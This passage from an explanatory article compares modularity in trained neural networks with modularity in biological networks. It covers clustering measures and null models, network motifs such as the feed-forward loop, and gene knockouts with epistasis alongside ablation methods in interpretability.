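The result for CIFAR-10 without dropout is worse than it looks in the table, because five of the ten networks were less clustered than all of their copies. These networks classified only 42% of new images correctly, but poor accuracy cannot fully explain this, since the networks with dropout were no more accurate and nearly all were clustered. Filan and colleagues expected dropout to reduce clustering, because it discourages a neuron from relying on a few others. They did not explain why it had the opposite effect.

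Even where the results are clear, the effect is small. In the Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout, an average of 47% of a cluster's edge weight led out of the cluster, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Gradient descent alone did not produce the clusters, which seem to accompany learning even when there is no pattern to learn. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and none was more clustered than all its copies. With 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and each was more clustered than all its copies.

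### Larger networks and other training methods

The 2021 study divided each network into twelve clusters and compared it with 50 shuffled copies, usually testing five networks per condition. Every MLP trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with or without dropout, had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. Pruning lowered the n-cut, but the networks were more clustered than chance even without it.

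Common penalties on large weights changed the result. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. None of the ten MLPs with an L1 penalty had a lower n-cut than all its copies, before or after pruning. Of the ten with an L2 penalty, one did before pruning and six did afterwards. Some networks with an L2 penalty had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Since such a low score did not reflect how clustered most of the network was, Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until this no longer happened.

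The result also depends on the number of clusters. With four, seven or ten clusters, nearly all of 40 pruned MLPs had a lower n-cut than all of their own copies, but with two clusters none did, so whatever structure these networks have is not a division into two halves.

Filan and colleagues also tried a task with two separable parts. They placed two digits side by side and trained MLPs to output the last digit of their sum. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the average of the shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 below when both digits were the same and the network only had to output that digit. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the two tasks gave similar reductions, 0.41 and 0.35.

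The evidence for clustering was weaker in CNNs. None of 40 small pruned CNNs had a lower n-cut than all its copies. Among VGG networks, which are larger CNNs, trained on CIFAR-10, nine of the ten trained with both pruning and dropout had a lower n-cut than all their copies, but almost none of the others did.

Six CNNs that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. This is the study's best evidence that the effect extends beyond toy problems, but the differences were only about 1% to 7%. As with Q, a tiny effect can be highly significant. ResNet-34 was more than 30 standard deviations below its copies, with an n-cut of 6.318 against 6.375. ResNet-18 had a much larger difference, 7.90 against 8.51, but was only about two standard deviations below its copies.

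According to other researchers, Filan later reported that the team had rerun the experiments with a different measure of modularity and found no more modularity than expected by chance. This account is second-hand and the measure is unspecified, so it cannot overturn the published numbers. It is consistent with those researchers' own early experience, in which a measure based on weights and one based on derivatives could give conflicting results about whether a network was modular.

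### What counts as chance

Each kind of random network tests a different explanation for a low n-cut.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a lower n-cut in the trained network shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | The architecture | Training or pruning has made the weights more clustered |
| All weights shuffled within each layer | Each layer's set of weights, including zeros | The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their sizes |
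| Surviving weights shuffled after pruning | The pattern of pruned connections as well | The sizes of the surviving weights add to the clustering |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each neuron's number of connections | Differences in the number of connections are not the whole explanation |

A trained network can be more clustered than networks at initialisation but less clustered than its own shuffled copies. Before pruning, the MNIST networks trained with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 9.06 (lower means more clustered), compared with 10.2 to 10.4 for MLPs at initialisation and 6.50 for shuffled copies of the trained networks. The shuffled copies probably score lower because an L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, and scattering the large weights at random creates small groups that are easy to cut off.

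Random initialisation is a particularly weak comparison for pruned networks. The networks trained on random noise, which had learned nothing, still dropped to about 9.3 after pruning, and so did their shuffled copies, so sparsity alone explains that drop. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the surviving weights of some pruned MLPs. The trained networks were more clustered than these copies too, so the pattern of pruned connections does not fully explain their clustering.

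Degree-preserving rewiring, the usual choice in biology, does not work on an unpruned MLP. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so there is no free place to move an edge. Neurons differ in the total weight of their connections, and shuffling a whole layer's weights evens out these totals. A trained network may therefore differ from its shuffled copies partly because some of its neurons have much larger weights than others.

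*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that artificial networks wired like a connectome, a map of the connections between an animal's neurons, seemed to have an advantage over random networks with similar overall statistics. The advantage disappeared when the random networks also kept each neuron's number of connections. The study did not measure clustering, but trained networks could similarly seem more clustered than chance only because the random networks used for comparison don't keep each neuron's number of connections.

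Preserving total weights as well is harder. The rewiring in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) keeps each neuron's total outgoing weight but not its total incoming weight. It does destroy the connectome's community structure, as a null model for clustering should.

### Transformers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to Filan's experiments on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Each of its 12 blocks contains a small MLP as well as attention heads. Zhang turned each MLP into a separate graph of 4,608 nodes and divided it into 12 clusters. Without any pruning, each graph had a lower n-cut than the average of its 20 shuffled copies. The difference averaged 0.27 and was largest in the first three blocks.

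The n-cut of the copies varied by only about 0.002, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference of 0.27. But with 12 clusters, that difference means the share of edge weight leaving an average cluster was only about 2 percentage points lower than in the copies. Pruning 70% of the weights raised the difference to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03, or nearly 9 points. At 70%, the difference was only 0.33 when the copies kept the pattern of removed weights, so most of the increase came from that pattern. Each graph covers the MLP of one block, so the method cannot detect a module that spans several blocks or includes attention heads.

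For language models, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated how well each component's output lines up with what each later component reads from the residual stream:

C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖)

The earlier component writes through the matrix W, the later one reads through the matrix R, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. If the two components were oriented at random, the average of C² would be exactly 1/d, where d is the number of values in the residual stream.

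Wang applied this test to seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model, 70% to 89% of attention-head pairs were at least two standard deviations from the random average, some above and some below. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the figure was about 4%. Training organises these connections, but the test measures one pair at a time, so it does not show that heads form groups.

Wang kept the strongest connections between attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model and ran the Louvain method on the resulting graph of 133 heads and 717 links. The method found five groups, with a modularity of Q = 0.283. This score alone is not evidence of clustering, because the formula that Guimerà and colleagues derived for random graphs gives roughly 0.27 for the same number of nodes and links. The groups may still be meaningful, since in all ten runs one group of about 30 heads contained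 all five of the model's induction heads, which help it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

The same caution about Q applies to *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduces a new type of language model and reports that its weights develop positive modularity during training.

*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) measured clustering from neurons' correlated activity instead of their weights. In two language models, neurons with an unusually large effect on the prediction of rare words and word fragments were no more clustered than randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. In GPT-2 XL, for example, two groups of these neurons scored 0.07 and 0.11, and the random neurons scored 0.09. This shows that these neurons do not form modules of their own, but leaves open whether the layer as a whole has modules.

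### The same function with different weights

Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10 makes its activation ten times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function, but its graph is different.

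An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. Each input feeds only its own hidden neuron, each hidden neuron feeds both outputs, and all six weights are 1. The best division into two groups puts one input, its hidden neuron and one output in each group. Each group has a volume of 6, with 2 units of weight connecting it to the other group, so the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/6 ≈ 0.67. Rescaling both hidden neurons changes their input weights to 10 and their output weights to 0.1. Each group then has a volume of 20.4, with only 0.2 units of weight connecting it to the other, so the n-cut falls to 0.02 and Q rises from 0.17 to 0.49. The network now looks almost perfectly modular, although both outputs still depend equally on both inputs.

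Multiplying every weight in the network by the same number changes neither score. Comparing the network with shuffled copies only partly protects against uneven rescaling. If one neuron has much larger incoming weights than the others in its layer, shuffling spreads those weights over the whole layer, so the copies no longer have the same distortion as the original.

Filan and colleagues addressed the problem in MLPs by rescaling each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights had a fixed overall size, then adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate. But they did this only when training networks to be clusterable, because training could otherwise lower the n-cut by rescaling alone. Their other MLP results use raw weights. Ordinary training does not reward a lower n-cut, but comparisons between training methods are less reliable. An L2 penalty, for example, favours incoming and outgoing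 weights of similar size, so it can change the graph without changing the function the network computes.

Some CNNs use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values. Filan and colleagues included this rescaling in the edges, which removes the effect of scaling a channel's incoming weights. One can still increase the normalisation's learned scale and shrink the next layer's weights to match.

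Zhang also used raw absolute weights. DeiT-III uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, so rescaling the weights around its hidden neurons does not preserve the model's output exactly. However, the model multiplies the inputs to each MLP by learned factors, and increasing one of these factors while shrinking the weights that follow to compensate would again change the graph without changing the output.

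Li and colleagues multiply the matrices inside each attention head before measuring a connection, so rescaling within a head cancels out, but heads with large weights overall still get strong edges to many others. Wang also divides by the size of both matrices, which makes C independent of scale. Between two neurons, C depends only on the angle between the direction one writes in and the direction the other reads in.

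## Do recurring wiring patterns say anything about function?

Q and the n-cut measure how well a network divides into large groups. Motif analysis instead looks for wiring patterns among three or four nodes that occur more often than in a null model. A motif is not necessarily a module, since its nodes can have many connections to the rest of the network. Biologists became interested in motifs because an unusually common pattern might perform the same function wherever it occurs. If so, a list of motifs would help people interpret a large wiring diagram.

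### Counting small patterns

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, set out the method for directed graphs. A computer goes through every connected set of three nodes, works out which of 13 possible patterns it forms, and counts each pattern. It does the same for sets of four nodes, which can form 199 patterns. It then repeats the counts in copies of the network made by degree-preserving rewiring. The z-score for each pattern is

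Z = (N_real − N_rand)/σ

Here N_real is the count in the real network, N_rand is the average count in the copies, and σ is the standard deviation of the copies' counts.

In a feed-forward loop, X has edges to Y and Z, and Y also has an edge to Z. The *E. coli* transcription network contained 40 of these loops, while its 1,000 randomized copies had an average of 7, with a standard deviation of 3. These figures give a z-score of (40 − 7)/3 = 11. The published score is 10, and the two differ because the printed figures are rounded.

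The other pattern in the table is the bi-fan, in which X and Y both have edges to both Z and W.

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Copies (mean ± σ) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* genes | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast genes | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
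| *C. elegans* neurons | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |

Milo and colleagues counted a pattern as a motif if a randomised copy had less than a 1% chance of containing it at least as often as the real network. It also had to occur at least four times in completely separate sets of nodes. For four-node patterns, the randomised copies also had to match the real network's three-node counts, so that a pattern couldn't qualify only because it contained a common smaller one. In *E. coli*, only the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan met these conditions.

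As with Q, a statistically significant result can reflect a small effect. Feed-forward loops were nearly six times as common in the *E. coli* network as in its randomized copies, but only 39% more common in the worm's network than in its copies. Z also tends to grow with network size. The feed-forward loop had a Z of 400 in an electronic chip with 23,843 nodes.

### How a feed-forward loop filters out brief signals

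The genes that let *E. coli* feed on the sugar arabinose are a well-studied example. When glucose runs low, the cell makes more cAMP, a small molecule that activates the transcription factor CRP. As Domedel-Puig, Pournara and Wernisch (2010) describe in *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs*, CRP switches on the gene for a second transcription factor, AraC. Together, CRP and AraC then switch on *araBAD*, a group of genes for breaking down arabinose. CRP is therefore X, AraC is Y and *araBAD* is Z.

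Suppose that Z needs both X and Y. When X becomes active, the cell starts to make Y at a rate β and loses it at a rate α times its concentration, so that

Y(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

Z switches on only when Y reaches some threshold K, which takes a time

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − αK/β)]

If the threshold is half of Y's final level, T is ln 2/α, which is also the half-life of Y. A signal shorter than T ends before Z switches on. But when X becomes inactive, Z switches off immediately, because it needs both X and Y.

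A simple chain from X to Y to Z would also block brief signals, but Z would stay on until Y fell below the threshold. The direct edge from X to Z removes this delay in switching off.

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested this in living bacteria. They abruptly raised or lowered cAMP and tracked the activity of the arabinose genes with a fluorescent protein. The genes responded late when cAMP rose and quickly when it fell, as the model predicts. The experiment measured responses to lasting changes, so the filtering of brief signals is inferred from the delay.

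Domedel-Puig and colleagues later fitted competing models to measurements from three *E. coli* pathways that biologists regard as feed-forward loops. Two of the pathways fitted well, but the third did so only after the researchers added extra time delays to the model.

### Motifs without selection

Milo and colleagues found the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan in gene networks, in the worm's nervous system and in some electronic chips. Food webs had different motifs. The team suggested that networks that process information share design constraints. Many researchers took motifs as evidence that natural selection had favoured particular patterns.

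Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that a motif can appear without such selection. They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with closer nodes more likely to be connected. The feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel (in which one node feeds two others that both feed a fourth) were significantly more common in this network than in 2,000 rewired copies. Milo and colleagues had reported the same three motifs in the worm.

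This is because rewiring ignores distance. If X connects to both Y and Z, then Y and Z are probably close to each other, which makes an edge between them more likely. In the rewired copies, Y and Z can be any distance apart.

Itzkovitz and Alon (2005) replied in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks* by working out what distance alone would predict. If nearby neurons connect at random, each edge of a triangle is equally likely to point either way. Two of the eight ways to direct the three edges make a feedback loop (X→Y→Z→X) and the other six make a feed-forward loop, so there should be one feedback loop for every three feed-forward loops. In the worm the ratio was about 1 to 22, and there were no feedback loops among connections of five or more synapses.

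Distance alone therefore cannot explain the worm's wiring, but distance combined with a preferred direction explains more of it. Sensory neurons are mostly in the head, and signals flow from them to the motor neurons, which makes feedback loops rare. A model with a strong directional bias gave ratios similar to those of the full network for several patterns. It could not explain why so many pairs of neurons connect in both directions, and it did not fit the network of strong connections. Itzkovitz and Alon took these failures as a sign of selection for function, but some other constraint missing from the model could also be responsible.

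Distance is less relevant to gene networks, but the way a network grows can have a similar effect. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues grew networks by adding nodes that were more likely to connect to well-connected ones. Feed-forward loops were more common than in the rewired copies when edges ran from older nodes to newer ones, and less common when edges pointed in random directions. Gene duplication can also create motifs, since copying a gene that has two regulators produces a bi-fan if the copy keeps both.

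Two observations favour selection. Milo and colleagues noted that the motifs occur in unrelated groups of genes, which makes it unlikely that all the loops are copies of one original, though a general growth rule could affect unrelated genes too. Motifs also appeared in circuits that Kashtan and Alon evolved on a computer. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues proposed checking whether different organisms use the same motif to control the same protein. If they do, that would be better evidence for selection than a high Z, which only rules out the null model used.

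### One pattern, several behaviours

Even if selection favoured a motif, the motif may have more than one function. The arabinose loop delays switching on because its output needs both regulators. *Evolution and Dynamics of Regulatory Architectures Controlling Polymyxin B Resistance* points out that the same wiring can delay switching off instead if either regulator is enough. If X activates Z while Y represses it, the output can be a pulse, which *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) attributes to the time Y needs to build up.

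Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, made the same argument about the bi-fan. They modelled five variants, based on examples in yeast, with about 30 equations for the binding of transcription factors and the production of RNA and protein. In two of the variants, all four edges were activating, but one responded only when both inputs were present and the other responded to either. These two differed only in whether a gene needed both of its activators, which a wiring diagram does not show even if its edges have signs. A third variant passed its inputs through to its outputs.

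Measurements in bacteria also show that loops with the same wiring can behave differently. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops*, identified 393 feed-forward loops in *E. coli* with CRP as X. Each of a loop's three edges can activate or repress, so there are eight types, all of which occurred. The researchers then measured gene activity at different doses of cAMP in bacteria that could not make their own. The activity of some genes rose with the dose, that of others fell, and that of others peaked at a middle dose. Loops in which X activates Y and Z while Y represses Z appeared in all three groups. Other regulators missing from the databases may explain some of this variety. The experiment measured responses to dose, not timing, so it does not contradict the delay in the arabinose genes.

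In a partial defence of motifs, Ahnert and Fink (2016) argue in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* that a motif's structure shapes general properties of its behaviour, even though it does not strongly determine which patterns of gene activity the motif can produce. They treated genes as either on or off and examined 104 three-node motifs. A network of this kind eventually settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. They measured how its possible starting states divide among these outcomes, and how many different cycle lengths each motif could produce. Knowing these properties narrows down what a motif can do, but is not enough to tell what it does in a particular cell.

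### Counting patterns in layered networks

Many artificial networks allow only a few of these patterns. In an MLP, edges run only from one layer to the next. A feed-forward loop is therefore impossible, because the edge from X to Z would have to skip Y's layer. Only 3 of the 13 three-node patterns can occur (a chain, one neuron feeding two, and two neurons feeding one), and only 10 of the 199 four-node patterns can.

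*Motif Counting in Complex Networks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar restriction in bipartite graphs, which have two groups of nodes and edges only between the groups. These graphs cannot contain triangles, so researchers count "butterflies", in which two nodes in one group both connect to the same two nodes in the other. A butterfly between two layers of an MLP is a bi-fan.

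Unpruned layers also contain every permitted pattern. The grid-world networks of Soligo and colleagues have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each layer has 496 pairs of neurons, so there are 496² = 246,016 bi-fans between the layers, whatever the weights. Every randomised copy has the same number, so N_real − N_rand and σ are both zero and Z is undefined.

One solution is to count only strong connections, as Milo and colleagues did for the worm by requiring at least five synapses. If the strongest 10% of weights were scattered at random between the two layers, about 25 bi-fans would remain (246,016 × 0.1⁴), and a trained network could have more or fewer. But the result would depend on the cut-off and, in a ReLU network, on the scale of each neuron's weights, which can change without affecting what the network computes.

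Another option is to keep all the connections and use their signs. A bi-fan has seven distinct arrangements of positive and negative edges, and shuffling the signs would give a null model. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the signs, so this count avoids the problem of scale. However, it treats a negligible weight the same as a large one.

Transformers have the opposite problem to MLPs, because the residual stream lets a component read the output of every earlier layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and any three heads from different layers form a feed-forward loop, giving 380,160 loops. A motif test would again need a cut-off, and its null model would have to preserve the layer order. Ordinary rewiring can create edges from later layers to earlier ones, turning some triangles into feedback loops. Feed-forward loops would then seem unusually common in the real model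 because information flows one way through it, much as in the worm.

### A census of small recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can contain all 13 connected three-node patterns. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained every possible network of four neurons in which no neuron connects to itself. Such a network has 12 possible connections, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 networks. Each neuron received one binary input, the network ran for three steps, and a separate neuron read out a 0 or a 1.

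Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions from inputs to output. Talpir and Schneidman trained every network on every function, from up to ten random starting points. A network's score was the share of functions it learned to compute without error.

They then counted 16 three-node patterns in each network: the 13 connected ones and three in which at least one node has no edges. They trained a separate neural network on half of the networks to predict the scores from these counts, and tested it on the other half. Its predictions were nearly perfect, whereas the number of connections alone predicted the scores poorly. But the counts of connections, 2-cycles (pairs of neurons connected in both directions) and 3-cycles (three-neuron feedback loops) were together enough to achieve most of this accuracy.

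The networks' small size makes the near-perfect prediction less impressive. A four-neuron network has only four sets of three neurons, and each connection appears in two of them, so the pattern counts describe almost the whole network. The 4,096 networks are also relabelled versions of only 218 distinct wirings. A random split puts versions of most wirings in both halves, so the predictor could do well by memorising each wiring's score.

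The comparison between predictors is more useful because it suggests that the numbers of connections and short cycles account for most of the differences in ability. Talpir and Schneidman used raw counts without a null model, so they did not test whether patterns with a high Z are especially useful.

They found better evidence for the role of cycles in networks of up to 100 neurons, ten of which received inputs. Networks built with extra 3-cycles approximated random functions more accurately than ordinary random networks with about as many connections, except among the largest and densest networks, which already had many 3-cycles. Networks without cycles did poorly, and so did networks that had no 3-cycles but let signals spread widely, which suggests that cycles do more than spread information.

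Talpir and Schneidman suggest that cycles provide short-term memory. Cycles may matter partly because the networks were not allowed self-connections, which would give a neuron another way to retain information. Allowing self-connections improved performance in three-neuron networks.

These results do not apply directly to MLPs or to a single pass through a transformer, because neither contains cycles. They also differ from findings in *E. coli*, where the only three-node motif was the feed-forward loop. Patterns that help a small network compute arbitrary functions are not necessarily the ones that become common through evolution.

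### Patterns defined by what their parts do

Interpretability researchers also use "motif" more loosely, for an arrangement that recurs in different circuits and is recognised by what its features or components do. For example, two attention heads can work together to continue repeated text. The earlier head marks each word with information about the word before it. The later one, called the induction head, uses this information to find where the current word appeared before and predict the word that followed it. In a wiring diagram, this mechanism is one edge between two nodes, so a count of wiring patterns would not single it out. Researchers identify it by observing how the heads behave and by intervening on them.

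Labelling the nodes by function links wiring patterns more closely to function. *Information content of colored motifs in complex networks* (Adami, Qian and colleagues, 2011) labelled the worm's neurons as sensory neurons, interneurons or motor neurons, then kept the wiring fixed and shuffled the labels 1,000 times. Connections from sensory neurons to interneurons were more common than in the shuffled versions, and connections from motor neurons to sensory neurons were rarer.

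For each of the 13 three-node patterns, they used the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p to measure how varied the label combinations were, where p is the share of each combination. The real network had a lower entropy than every shuffled version for all 13 patterns, so even patterns with unremarkable wiring had unusual combinations of labels. Some of this difference follows from what the labels mean, since sensory neurons bring signals in and motor neurons send them to muscles.

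Researchers could apply the same test to a language-model circuit by labelling its components and shuffling the labels within each layer. They would still need a cut-off for weak connections, because shuffling labels within the layers of a fully connected graph changes none of the counts. The labels would also have to come from evidence other than the wiring, such as the inputs that activate each component, or the test would be circular.

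## What do single and double knockouts reveal about modules?

Knockouts provide evidence about function that does not depend on the wiring. A geneticist deletes a gene and measures how well the cells grow without it. But deleting one gene at a time misses a lot. Only about 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 genes in baker's yeast are essential under standard laboratory conditions, as Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) note in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. Some of the others matter only under different conditions, and some have a backup. If either of two genes can do a job, deleting one has no visible effect, so a geneticist has to delete both to discover what they do.

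### Measuring the interaction between two genes

Let W_x be the growth rate of cells without gene x, divided by the growth rate of normal cells. If genes x and y work independently, losing y should slow growth by the same proportion whether or not x is present. The expected fitness of the double mutant is then W_x·W_y, and epistasis is the difference between the observed and expected values:

ε = W_xy − W_x·W_y

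Suppose cells grow at 0.9 of the normal rate without x and at 0.8 without y. The double mutant is then predicted to grow at 0.72. If it grows at 0.2, then ε = −0.52, and the two losses together do far more harm than expected. If it grows at 0.8, then ε = +0.08, and losing x does no further harm once y is missing, as would happen if both genes belonged to a pathway that the loss of y had already stopped.

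Synthetic lethality is the extreme negative case, in which cells survive the loss of either gene but not of both. *Prediction of lethal and synthetically lethal knock-outs in regulatory networks* (Boldhaus, Greil and Klemm, 2011) extends the definition to larger sets of genes, where removing the whole set is lethal but removing any smaller part of it is not. If any one of three genes can do a job, then neither single nor double knockouts will reveal it.

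Epistasis, like a modularity score, depends on a null model. *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks* (Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev, 2015) compares multiplication with three other rules. One predicts that the double mutant will be as fit as the less fit single mutant, which is 0.8 in the example. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.75 would then have positive epistasis under multiplication but negative epistasis under this rule. In simulations of three cell-signalling networks, the best-fitting rule varied with the network and the outcome measured. The sign of a weak interaction is therefore unreliable, but a double mutant with a fitness of 0.2 would have negative epistasis under all four rules.

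### Grouping genes by their interactions

Geneticists learn more by measuring a gene's epistasis with thousands of others, which gives the gene's interaction profile. Suppose a cell needs at least one of two pathways to survive, and the first requires genes A and B while the second requires C and D. Losing either A or B stops the first pathway, so each is synthetically lethal with C and with D. A and B therefore have matching profiles, although losing both is no worse than losing one. Grouping genes by profile correctly puts A with B, whereas grouping genes that are synthetically lethal with each other would put A with C.

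Costanzo and colleagues used automated crosses to make about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 yeast genes. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Cells cannot live without essential genes, so the team mostly studied these genes through mutant versions that work poorly at certain temperatures.

They then grouped genes by the correlation between their profiles. Correlations above 0.4 gave small clusters that often matched protein complexes (several proteins bound together) or pathways. Between 0.2 and 0.4, these merged into larger clusters that matched broader processes such as DNA repair, and between 0.05 and 0.2 into clusters that matched compartments such as the nucleus. The modules are nested, so there is no single correct number of them.

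This grouping used only growth measurements and led to testable predictions. One little-studied essential gene had a profile like those of genes that process the ends of messenger RNA, and its mutants turned out to have defects in this process. However, the hierarchy included only 936 mutants, each with at least one very similar partner. About 1,000 of the genes tested had few interactions in the single growth condition used.

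The sign of the interactions inside a module also depends on the type of damage. Of 44 complexes made up mostly of essential genes, 35 had unusually many negative interactions among their members. Of 97 complexes made up mostly of non-essential genes, only 5 did, while 20 had unusually many positive ones. Deleting one member of a non-essential complex can disable it completely, leaving little for a second deletion to harm. The mutations in essential genes only weaken a complex, so a second mutation can do much more damage.

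Segrè and colleagues had earlier looked for modules in a computer model of yeast metabolism, which finds the reaction rates that give the fastest growth. According to *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding*, they found that modules interact "monochromatically", meaning that the interactions between any two modules are mostly positive or mostly negative. This would be useful because a single sign would summarise the relationship between two modules.

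Measurements in real yeast give much less support for this. *Protein Complexes are Central in the Yeast Genetic Landscape* (Michaut, Baryshnikova and colleagues, 2011) examined about 5.4 million gene pairs. Only 10% of known biological processes, and fewer than 1% of the connections between processes, were monochromatic. The tests differed slightly, because Segrè and colleagues searched for monochromatic groups, while Michaut and colleagues used groups that biologists had already defined. But the kind of model that Segrè and colleagues used fails to predict two thirds of the epistasis observed in yeast, so their result is weak evidence about real cells.

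### Where synthetic lethal pairs lie

The two genes of a synthetic lethal pair might be duplicates inside one module, or they might belong to two modules that can replace each other. Hintze and Adami (2008), in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, investigated this with artificial cells that evolved on a computer. The cells had a simplified chemistry of 608 molecules and reproduced faster if they made complex molecules from simple ones. One evolved network had 969 nodes, including 534 genes. For 44 pairs of these genes, removing either gene alone did not reduce the cell's fitness, but removing both did. Hintze and Adami counted such pairs as synthetic lethal even if the cell survived.

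They then removed nodes one by one, each time choosing the node that lay on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes. Such nodes tend to connect modules, so removing them should separate the modules before breaking up their interiors. The synthetic lethal pairs mostly stayed connected, which suggests that they lay within modules.

In rescue pairs, doubling the activity of one gene makes up for at least part of the harm from reducing the other's activity tenfold. These pairs separated sooner than random pairs, even though they were closer together on average, which suggests that the two genes often belong to different modules.

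The same test on a network of 1,038 yeast proteins gave only partly the same result. Synthetic lethal pairs again stayed connected longest, but rescue pairs also stayed connected longer than random pairs. A second method of finding modules gave the same order in yeast but no clear order in the artificial network. Distance also explains some of the result, since the synthetic lethal pairs were very close together and nearby nodes are harder to separate. Almost all synthetic lethality in the artificial cells came from simple redundancy, whereas in yeast it can be indirect.

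The much larger yeast screen supports a weaker version of the claim. Costanzo and colleagues found that negative interactions were more common within modules than between them, and that the strongest ones tended to join closely related genes. Yet only 43% of the negative interactions between non-essential genes joined genes from the same complex, process or compartment. Synthetic lethality therefore hints that two genes share a module, but comparing their full interaction profiles gives better evidence.

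### From fitness to loss

When researchers ablate part of a neural network, they usually measure its loss instead of fitness. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or part of a word). A higher loss means worse performance, unlike a higher fitness.

Suppose that ablating component x multiplies the probability of the correct token by W_x. The loss then rises by d_x = −ln W_x. If x and y act independently in the geneticist's sense, ablating both multiplies the probability by W_x·W_y, and the loss rises by

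−ln(W_x·W_y) = d_x + d_y

Multiplying probabilities is therefore the same as adding increases in loss, so the corresponding measure of epistasis is

E = d_xy − d_x − d_y

The earlier values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give loss increases of 0.105, 0.223 and 1.609, so E = +1.28. The sign is now positive because harm lowers fitness but raises loss. The size also differs because ε is the difference between two fitness values, while E is the logarithm of their ratio.

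### What to put in place of the missing part

A deleted gene makes no protein, but the next layer of a neural network still receives a number from an ablated neuron. The researcher has to choose that number, and the choice affects the result.

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. If a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a zero from it. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such an unusual value can itself act as a strong signal. The damage then comes from both the loss of the neuron's information and the unusual input.

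Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This usually disrupts the network less than setting the activation to zero, but it can also produce an abnormal value. For example, a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10 could have a mean of 5, a value that never occurs in normal use.

Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input. The neuron really does produce this value, but it may not fit the rest of the network's activity. If two attention heads both carry the name of a sentence's subject, replacing the output of one can leave the network with two conflicting names, a combination that might never occur otherwise.

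Mean and resample ablation also remove less than zero ablation does. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. This helps to isolate a narrow task, because it preserves a component's general contribution to processing English, for example. But a component that always supplies the same essential value will look useless.

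*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead chooses the constant that gives the lowest loss. This makes the replacement value itself less likely to cause the damage, but each component needs its own search.

Researchers generally consider zero ablation the harshest common method for language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to maintain performance when the rest were zeroed than when they were set to their means. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than using the mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that such networks commonly use ReLU, whose output is often exactly zero. The safest ablation therefore depends on the values a component normally takes,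 and an interaction is more convincing if it appears under several methods.

### Can structure predict the damage?

Researchers could skip many knockout experiments if unusual weights reliably marked important parts. Earlier work had found "super weights", single weights whose removal can ruin a language model. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested 22 models, 16 trained on text and six on DNA, to see whether similar structures occur more widely and whether their size or shape predicts their importance.

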